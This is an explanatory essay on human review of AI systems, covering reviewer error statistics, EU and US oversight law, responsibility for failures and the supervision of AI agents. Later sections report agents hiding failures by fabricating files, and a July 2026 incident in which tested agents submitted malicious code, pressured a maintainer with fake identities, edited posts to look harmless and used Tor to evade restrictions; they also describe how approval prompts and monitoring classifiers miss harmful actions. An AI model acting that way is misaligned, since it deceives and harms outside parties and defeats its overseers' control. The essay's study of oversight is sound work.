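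A second reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how the two votes are combined. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches 60 percent of errors and overturns 5 percent of correct recommendations, is joined by a colleague who has the same rates and judges independently. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The last column counts a missed error as 10 units of harm and a false override as 1, as in the example of the houses after an earthquake.

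| Arrangement | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors after review | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 247.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 42 | 92.6 | 100.6 | 172.6 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 18 | 2.4 | 34.4 | 322.4 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, requiring two votes to override the system is the best arrangement and the only one that improves on the system alone. If a missed error is far worse, either reviewer should be able to stop the action. These figures are optimistic, because some faults in a file will mislead both people who read it. If the second reviewer also sees the first one's signature, that signature becomes another anchor.

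Protecting reviewers who override recommendations would address the imbalance in penalties. An employer could examine wrong approvals as closely as wrong overrides and stop counting overrides against a reviewer's productivity. Experiments on this are harder to find than experiments on screen design, though the *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. The protection should not cover careless objections, because a reviewer who faces no penalty for a wrong override may start objecting on weak grounds, which raises the false override rate.

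Planted errors are the most useful of these measures because they show whether the others are working. Neely proposes that executives who rely on human review plant known errors in the work, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set limits at which the machine must hand over the decision. Planting also makes errors less rare. If 1 percent of real recommendations are wrong and an agency adds two planted errors to every 100 cases, a reviewer sees an error about three times as often.

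The test needs enough planted errors to measure reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Someone also has to find every planted error that reviewers miss and remove it before it takes effect, which makes the method much safer for insurance claims than for a live list of military targets.

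## What the law expects reviewers to know, and who is blamed

Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on human review, lists what a reviewer must be able to do and requires companies to make that possible, but it sets no target for how many mistakes the reviewer should catch.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or helps decide who gets into a university. The company that develops such a system is its *provider*, and the organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the article as it stood in July 2026.

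Suppose a university buys a program that scores applicants, and an employee reviews each proposed rejection. The article lists five things the provider must enable the employee to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

A reviewer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the program and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results. This covers much of what she needs to know about the operating domain. If the developers tested the program only on applicants with European degrees, she should know that before she reviews an applicant with a Brazilian degree. She doesn't need to know the program's inner workings, because the law requires her to understand only the "relevant" capacities and limitations.

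**Remain aware of automation bias.** Sterz and colleagues find this clause out of place because it singles out one psychological problem among many, such as exhaustion and lack of motivation. It is probably also the least useful of the five. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

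**Interpret the output correctly.** If the score predicts whether an applicant will finish the degree, the employee should not read it as a measure of talent. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list never mentions the system's input. An employee could interpret a low score correctly and still reject the wrong person because she does not know that the score came from another applicant's transcript.

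The reviewer must be free to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", so she can act on a doubt. But the clause does not stop her manager from counting overrides against her.

**Stop the system.** A stop button is very important for a moving machine but matters little for a list of scores. The system has to halt "in a safe state", so a self-driving car that stopped in the fast lane would not comply.

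The article sets no minimum time for a review, and Sterz and colleagues expect that judges will have to work out for themselves what effectiveness means in each case. A court might well decide that someone with 20 seconds per applicant is not overseeing the program "effectively".

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can block the action. As in the earlier calculation for two reviewers, this should catch more errors but also cause more false overrides, which is reasonable if a wrong match could get an innocent person detained. However, the rule does not apply to police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the authorities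 most likely to detain someone.

### What the provider and the deployer must supply

Most of the reviewer's knowledge starts with the provider. Under Article 13 (European Commission, *Article 13*), each high-risk system needs instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs.

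These instructions go to the deployer, so the employee sees them only if the university passes them on. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

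The table compares these duties with the four kinds of knowledge a reviewer needs.

| Knowledge | What the articles require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The case | A competent, trained and supported reviewer | Whether she can get evidence from outside the system, and how long she has |
| The data | Specifications for input data, when appropriate. A deployer that controls the input must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. | Where each record came from and when someone last confirmed it |
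| The system's behaviour | Tested accuracy, known limits and, when appropriate, results for particular groups | How often it is wrong in cases like the one on the screen |
| The values | The system's intended purpose | How the provider weighed one kind of mistake against the other |

The gap on data is smaller than it looks for records about people, because EU data protection law separately requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The gap on values is wider, because a provider can fully describe its program's purpose and accuracy without revealing that the program treats wrongly rejecting an applicant as a tenth as bad as wrongly admitting one.

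Article 26 states what qualities a reviewer needs, and the Act allows fines for deployers that ignore it. McClune's complaint in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody says who the reviewer is or how anyone will enforce the requirement is therefore only partly fair. But the Act doesn't say how to measure "necessary" competence, so an inspector could confirm that a reviewer attended a course without learning whether she can spot a wrong score.

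### When the duties apply

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few weeks beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and university admissions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

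If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly, so a firm could go on selling an unchanged hiring program for years. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation weakened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26 remains, so from December 2027 optional training will not be enough for people who review high-risk systems.

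The official drafts published so far give no guidance on what counts as good oversight. According to Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Commission missed a February deadline and released draft guidelines explaining which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the requirements to later documents. The amended Act now obliges the Commission to cover Articles 14 and 26 in its guidelines.

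Under the drafts, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the person's involvement does not change what the system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. However, adding a person can make a large legal difference under Europe's older data protection law.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but that person can still ask for a human to intervene.

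The word "solely" creates a loophole. Green notes that a company can avoid the restriction by having someone sign each decision, which encourages review that achieves nothing. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The right to ask for human intervention after a decision is also weak protection, because people must know about it and have the means to use it after the harm is done.

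The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made.

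The court was right to be sceptical of a human signature, because a loan officer who cannot find out why a score is low can add little to it. But it left national courts to decide how strong the score's influence has to be. As with the Catalan prison officials, a high rate of agreement does not show whether loan officers are careless or the score is usually right. The applicant is in much the same position either way, which may be reason enough to give them the same rights in both cases.

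Lenders might respond by encouraging staff to disagree more often. Green found official guidance warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A quota for disagreement would be a poor remedy. If a score is wrong 2 percent of the time, staff who overrule it in 10 percent of cases must be wrong in at least four out of five overrides.

The Court's next major ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that such a person is entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula, but it may be able to do so by explaining how far different personal data, such as a longer time at the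 same address, would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

That right belongs to the person affected, but it could also help reviewers. A company that must be able to tell a customer what would have changed the result could show the reviewer the same information. It would work much like the fairness monitor's altered applicants.

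### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Pentagon has its own rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgment over the use of force varies with the weapon and the situation, and that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it by deciding where, when and why to switch a system on. On this reading, the directive may allow an air defence battery to fire automatically, provided that a competent person chose the automatic mode for good reasons.

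The directive is a weaker guarantee than Article 14 for anyone who wants a person to consider each action. It is more demanding in another respect, because it requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before development and again before use. The Patriot shootdowns show why these requirements matter and why they may not be enough. The Army's tests had revealed the system's errors, but the crews never heard about them.

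The directive applies to weapons, so most of it probably doesn't cover a program like Maven, which proposes targets for people to attack by other means. Anyone reviewing its proposals must still obey the law of war, which requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's 2022 paper examines 41 laws, official guidelines and related documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

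The first problem is that these policies require abilities most people have not been shown to have. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges do override algorithms, but their overrides often make outcomes worse. None of the seven stricter policies defines "meaningful" precisely, and Green doubts that the measures they suggest, such as explanations, would help.

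The second flaw follows from the first. If policymakers believe that a person will catch the errors, they may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and can then blame that person when it fails. Green's main example is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit over a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, even the reviewer in the earlier table, who catches 60 percent of errors, would let through 384 wrong matches for every 1,000 reviewed. The detective may have done a bad job, but the department's leaders chose to run a search that produced so many false leads.

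Green also sees a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that may never change one is useless. This argument is convincing about the court's reasoning in *Loomis* but less so as a general rule, because a judge can give a score some weight, as with a witness's testimony, without letting it decide the sentence.

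Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which puts the burden of proof on the agency before it uses a system. The agency first has to show that the system is acceptable at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would in Green's view be ruled out however accurate they became. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs individual discretion:

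| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide. The algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases. | People decide. The algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit. |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together has to test the combination, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it, and plan to monitor their decisions afterwards. The agency then publishes its case, which an elected body or a public consultation has to approve. Green modeled the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

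At the time, Green found no policy that required such tests of people and algorithms together. The AI Act does require many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and to describe their human oversight, but describing oversight is much easier than passing a test of it.

### The reply: state the conditions, then meet them

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this evidence but think it is too early to give up on reviewers. They call the research mixed and cite the Allegheny County staff who compensated for faulty scores. They argue that nobody can fairly dismiss human oversight without first saying what would make it effective, which they do with their four conditions. Regulators could use these conditions to clarify the vague parts of Article 14 and identify what it leaves out, such as knowledge of the input.

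The two positions differ mainly on what to assume when evidence is lacking. Green would presume that a reviewer is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise, while Sterz and colleagues would look for the obstacles and remove them. Green's presumption is safer for systems that can do serious harm, because the four conditions can all appear to be met without being met in practice. But a list of conditions is more useful than a general warning for designing the arrangement that the agency will test. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, in which child injuries fell after teams received a score, suggests that agencies can get the kind of proof Green wants, though few could afford a trial with thousands of children.

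Part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. A perfect reviewer could make sure that a system works as intended, but that does not help if the system's purpose is unjust. In Green's view, such a reviewer would even make the system harder to object to, because its defenders could point to the quality of the checks. The four conditions do not address this problem and were not meant to.

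### Blame and what a person could have known

People are morally responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about the situation, a requirement philosophers call the *knowledge condition*. The Patriot crews had not heard about the system's errors, so they have a partial excuse.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. A doctor who misses a drug allergy because she never opened the patient's notes is to blame for not opening them. In such cases, people are to blame because they could have found out earlier and chose not to. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who bypassed the warnings about Iran cannot excuse themselves by saying they did not know about the school. The analyst who noticed the school and the managers who left the databases unconnected are in a different position from the commanders.

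AI may make this tracing harder. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*, which arises when a machine learns from experience and nobody, including its manufacturer, can predict what it will do. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer has the knowledge and control that blame requires, so when someone is wronged, nobody can fairly be blamed.

Adding a human reviewer does not close the responsibility gap if she cannot understand or change the recommendation. Her signature only makes it look as though someone is responsible. Sceptics can reply that true gaps are rare, because someone usually decided to use an unpredictable machine where it could hurt people. That person may not have foreseen the particular harm, but could have foreseen that some harm would occur. This reply works well for reckless decisions, but less well when everyone took reasonable care.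 In those cases, the strict answerability of Baum, Kiener and colleagues is more helpful because it does not require fault.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a different way to close the gap. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from campaigns about autonomous weapons, where almost everyone supported it but nobody had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it.

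The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander fires to stop enemy missiles, the system should fire at missiles and not at a friendly jet. The second, *tracing*, requires each outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and what its use may lead to, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible.

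Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A simple safety valve may track its users' reasons perfectly with nobody watching. A system can also fail to track its reviewers' moral reasons, as the hospital software did by predicting cost instead of need.

The account has trouble when people's reasons conflict. The hospital's accountants may have had good reasons to reduce spending, and the software tracked those reasons fairly well. Someone still has to decide whose reasons the system should follow. Tracing is also difficult in practice because knowledge is often divided. An engineer may understand the software and an operator the situation, but neither understands both.

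### The Uber crash in Tempe

Knowledge was divided in this way when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The warning described earlier came too late for the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to react, but she could still have seen Herzberg herself. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

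The board also listed failures by Uber. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its drivers or guarded against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Its software was not designed to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The year before, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

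In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the company and its technology. The term fits Tempe imperfectly because Vasquez was not merely a scapegoat. She had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, and she could have kept her eyes off her phone.

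The criminal case left out Uber's decision, made earlier and with better information than Vasquez had, to remove both the second person and the automatic brake that might have made up for a driver's lapse. Uber knew what its software could not do, and the research that Bainbridge cited in 1983 already gave companies reason to expect that some drivers would stop paying attention. We can blame Vasquez for looking away and still blame Uber more. If only the driver is punished, other companies have little reason to design the job differently.

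### An experiment on feeling responsible

How responsible reviewers feel may affect how hard they try. *Don't blame me*, the 2026 drone experiment, tested how this feeling changes when an AI narrows their options. It analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who supervised a delivery drone through ten short video flights.

In each flight, a sound signalled a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The AI's choices were reliable for the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced one. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they, the AI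 and its developer were.

People with a single option felt clearly less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt less informed and less involved in the crash. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. Ratings of the developer did not change between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

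The researchers find this somewhat encouraging, because designers could apparently remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a real choice remains. However, cutting six options to two did not measurably prevent crashes. Only cutting them to one did, and that also weakened the feeling of responsibility. The researchers reasonably ask what purpose the person serves if the AI is that good.

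The last flight allows a more troubling reading. No participant could have prevented the crash, whatever they chose. Those with several buttons felt responsible anyway. This is understandable, since they could not have known that every button was useless, but it means that the appearance of choice can create a sense of responsibility. An employer could produce it by giving reviewers two options that make no difference. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have solved the problem.

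Participants also rated the AI and its developer as equally responsible, as if the AI were a moral agent. A reviewer who sees a system this way may assume that it has already considered the ethics of a case, and look less carefully for what it left out. The study used a simulation with no real consequences, and its participants had little experience with drones, so professionals may react differently. It also measured only how responsible people felt, but courts and employers decide whom to punish. They may still blame a reviewer for an accident even if she had only one button to press and felt no responsibility.

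## Systems that act in many steps: whether human approval is workable

In the drone experiment, participants made only one decision per flight, and a sound signaled when to act. People who supervise an *AI agent* have a harder job. An agent uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps, with little instruction between steps. Its supervisor may have to judge hundreds of steps, with nothing to show which ones matter.

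### When a system acts instead of recommending

Suppose a city's housing office tells an AI agent to tidy its waiting list by removing people who no longer need a home. The agent emails 900 applicants, waits two days, and marks the 140 who haven't replied as inactive. An employee approves both the emails and the status changes because tidying a list sounds harmless. One of the 140 is a woman who lives in her car and can't read her email because her phone contract has lapsed.

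A system that only made recommendations might have shown the employee this woman's file and proposed removing her. The agent instead asked for permission to send some emails and then to update a database field. Neither request mentioned her, so the employee made a moral decision about her without realizing it.

An agent's actions can also have side effects. If a second program reads the same field, marking the woman inactive might cancel her place on a hostel's emergency list. The employee can't weigh that harm without knowing the second program exists.

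Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a misunderstanding, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Much of an agent's information comes from other machines. Mitchell and colleagues explain that one model may plan a task, another carry it out and a third evaluate the result, and that important information can get lost between them before a person sees anything. An agent may also misreport what a tool returned, and later steps build on the error. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues add that the person is sometimes the least reliable part of such a network, but may be essential when different parts disagree.

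The employee will probably learn what happened from the agent's own summary. "Removed 140 applicants who no longer need housing" would sound fine, but the agent's only evidence was that they had not answered an email. The reasons a model gives for an answer can leave out what determined it, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by substituting other sources or fabricating files. A reviewer therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent did not write and cannot edit.

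### The chance of catching every harmful step

Suppose a reviewer catches each harmful step with probability 0.9, which is much better than most people managed in the experiments described so far. If a task contains ten harmful steps and the catches are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At least one harmful step therefore gets through about 65 percent of the time. For a detection rate h and n harmful steps, the formula is

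chance that at least one gets through = 1 − hⁿ

| Harmful steps | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching all ten, the reviewer would need a detection rate of about 99.5 percent.

Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, because a tired reviewer tends to miss several steps in a row. If a reviewer catches every harmful step on nine tasks out of ten and none on the tenth, the detection rate is still 90 percent. Harmful steps now get through on only 10 percent of tasks, but all ten get through on those tasks.

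A long sequence can also help the reviewer. If an agent can do harm only by completing all ten steps, the reviewer needs to stop just one of them. If the catches are independent, the reviewer would miss all ten only once in ten billion tasks. The 65 percent figure applies when each step does harm by itself.

Both calculations assume that a harmful step looks harmful. In the housing office, neither step looked harmful, so the employee's detection rate may have been close to zero no matter how carefully they read each request.

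False overrides accumulate too. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless steps has a more than 99 percent chance of interrupting a harmless 100-step task at least once. People who want the task finished have a strong reason to review less strictly.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's article on how it built auto mode, and 97 percent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

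Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. A plan describes the agent's intended actions in terms a person can judge, while a permission request may show only one line of code from the middle of a job. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a change of mind.

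Anthropic tested users' attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

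The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. These low stakes do not explain the decline, because they were the same throughout. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain some of it. The published results do not include how often the testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether the testers' review did more good than harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions.

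Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some time switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop).

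Resilient Cyber calls this a deliberate change of strategy rather than recklessness. The strategy seems reasonable for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit, but it would be worse for the housing office, which can't take back an email. The figures count interruptions without showing whether users interrupted at the right moment. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, so part of the protection depended on the agent recognising when it was uncertain.

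### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills by describing how an agent overloads the person supervising it. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plan, reasoning, choice of tools and results, which often appear faster than anyone could read them.

People cope with reviewing many steps by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

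The argument is most original on training, where developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may reward such summaries whether or not the work behind them is good. The next version would then be even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop. They cite evidence that people prefer models that flatter them but do not show that the whole loop is already operating.

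Their remedies go beyond the breaks, rotation and practice discussed earlier. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the housing employee would see 140 names and the reason for each removal. Software could check anything that requires no judgement. Before an important approval, the screen could prompt the reviewer to say what evidence would change their mind. An employer could also choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

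Employers could look for signs of failing attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that the measures may stop being useful once people know about them. For example, a reviewer could leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

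Many of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and some are new proposals, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work with agents. Grouping changes seems promising for drafts and code, but it can't prevent harm from messages the agent has already sent.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Claude Code figures partly support the objection, since experienced users changed how they supervised the agent, but the figures don't show that these users caught more errors.

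Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help but, unlike some critics, do not expect them to solve the problem. They point out that reading this material takes the same attention that the work has already used up, so improving the screen cannot fix a workload that is too large.

A third objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody needs to supervise them. The paper responds that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that users' wishes can conflict. Those are good reasons to keep supervising today's agents. But if an agent's errors became rare enough, the earlier calculation of false overrides would count against checking every step. Someone would still have to verify the error rate.

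### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that some agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To find out what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

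In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

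The refusal shows that a person can stop an agent even when it is trying to deceive them. The maintainer's position probably helped. Maintainers expect to scrutinise code from strangers, they have no stake in the agent's task, and refusing leaves their project unchanged. A Claude Code user, by contrast, is waiting for the agent to finish a task they want done.

But one refusal does not establish a detection rate, and neither did Petrov's. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. An agent can also try the same thing on other projects, and its chance of getting past at least one person grows with the number of attempts, just as it grows with the number of harmful steps.

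A later reviewer who read only the agent's revised posts would have seen a more innocent exchange than the one that took place. The maintainer could avoid this problem by judging the code itself, but a reviewer often has only the agent's account.

### The power to stop a system and the knowledge of when to do it

AISI's staff could have ended the tests at any time, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. But for up to three days, they lacked the epistemic access to know that they should stop the tests.

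Nobody had set up live monitoring for this evaluation. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on the site that hosted the project. If the agent had not needed Tor, AISI might have found out later.

The institute had also accepted the risk of open internet access when it tested earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Its staff understood their test, but their knowledge of what the agents might do was out of date.

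A faster stop button would have made little difference here, so AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues similarly conclude that people can take back control of autonomous systems only once they notice harm, so such systems are suitable only where fatal consequences are unlikely.

Stopping the agent can also make things worse, for example if the housing employee halts it after it has removed 140 people but before it has told them how to appeal.

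### Alternatives to approving every step

An organisation can use people's attention in other ways than asking them to approve each action. The table compares six arrangements.

| Arrangement | What somebody has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only irreversible steps | Which steps nobody can undo | A step is less reversible than it looks, or many small steps add up |
| Set limits in advance | Which actions could do harm in situations that have not yet arisen | The agent finds a harmful route that the limits do not cover |
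| Sample and audit | What the agent did, from a record it did not write | The auditor finds the harm afterwards, or misses a rare case |
| Use AI to help the reviewer | How often the AI misses harm and blocks safe actions | The AI misreads what the user agreed to, or shares the agent's blind spots |
| Keep a stop control | When something is going wrong | The person notices too late, or stopping midway does harm |
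| Refuse to delegate the decision | Which decisions depend on a value judgement | The machine's description has already settled the judgement |

Approving only irreversible steps gives the reviewer more time for each. If five of a task's 200 steps are irreversible, two hours of review allows 24 minutes for each, compared with 36 seconds each if the reviewer approves all 200. Identifying those five is difficult. Anthropic lists mistakes in which an agent treats a shared resource as if it were only for testing. In the housing office, marking someone inactive seems easy to undo, but the hostel may give that person's bed to someone else in the meantime.

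Setting limits in advance lets people think before the work starts, when nobody is waiting for an answer. A technical limit, such as blocking access to most of the internet, also works no matter how persuasive the agent is. But people have to foresee the danger. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had given it standing permission to run some shell commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything.

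Auditing a sample of runs works best for problems that recur and offers no protection against a single catastrophic act. An auditor who read 12 of AISI's 122 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of the ten with unsanctioned actions. The audit would have come too late to prevent those actions but early enough to change the next test.

In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a second model approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It first checks the actions quickly, erring on the side of blocking, and then reconsiders any it flagged.

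In Anthropic's early tests, this second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But among 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. Even at the 89 percent detection rate from the later experiment, there would be about a 69 percent chance of missing at least one of ten dangerous commands, assuming the catches were independent.

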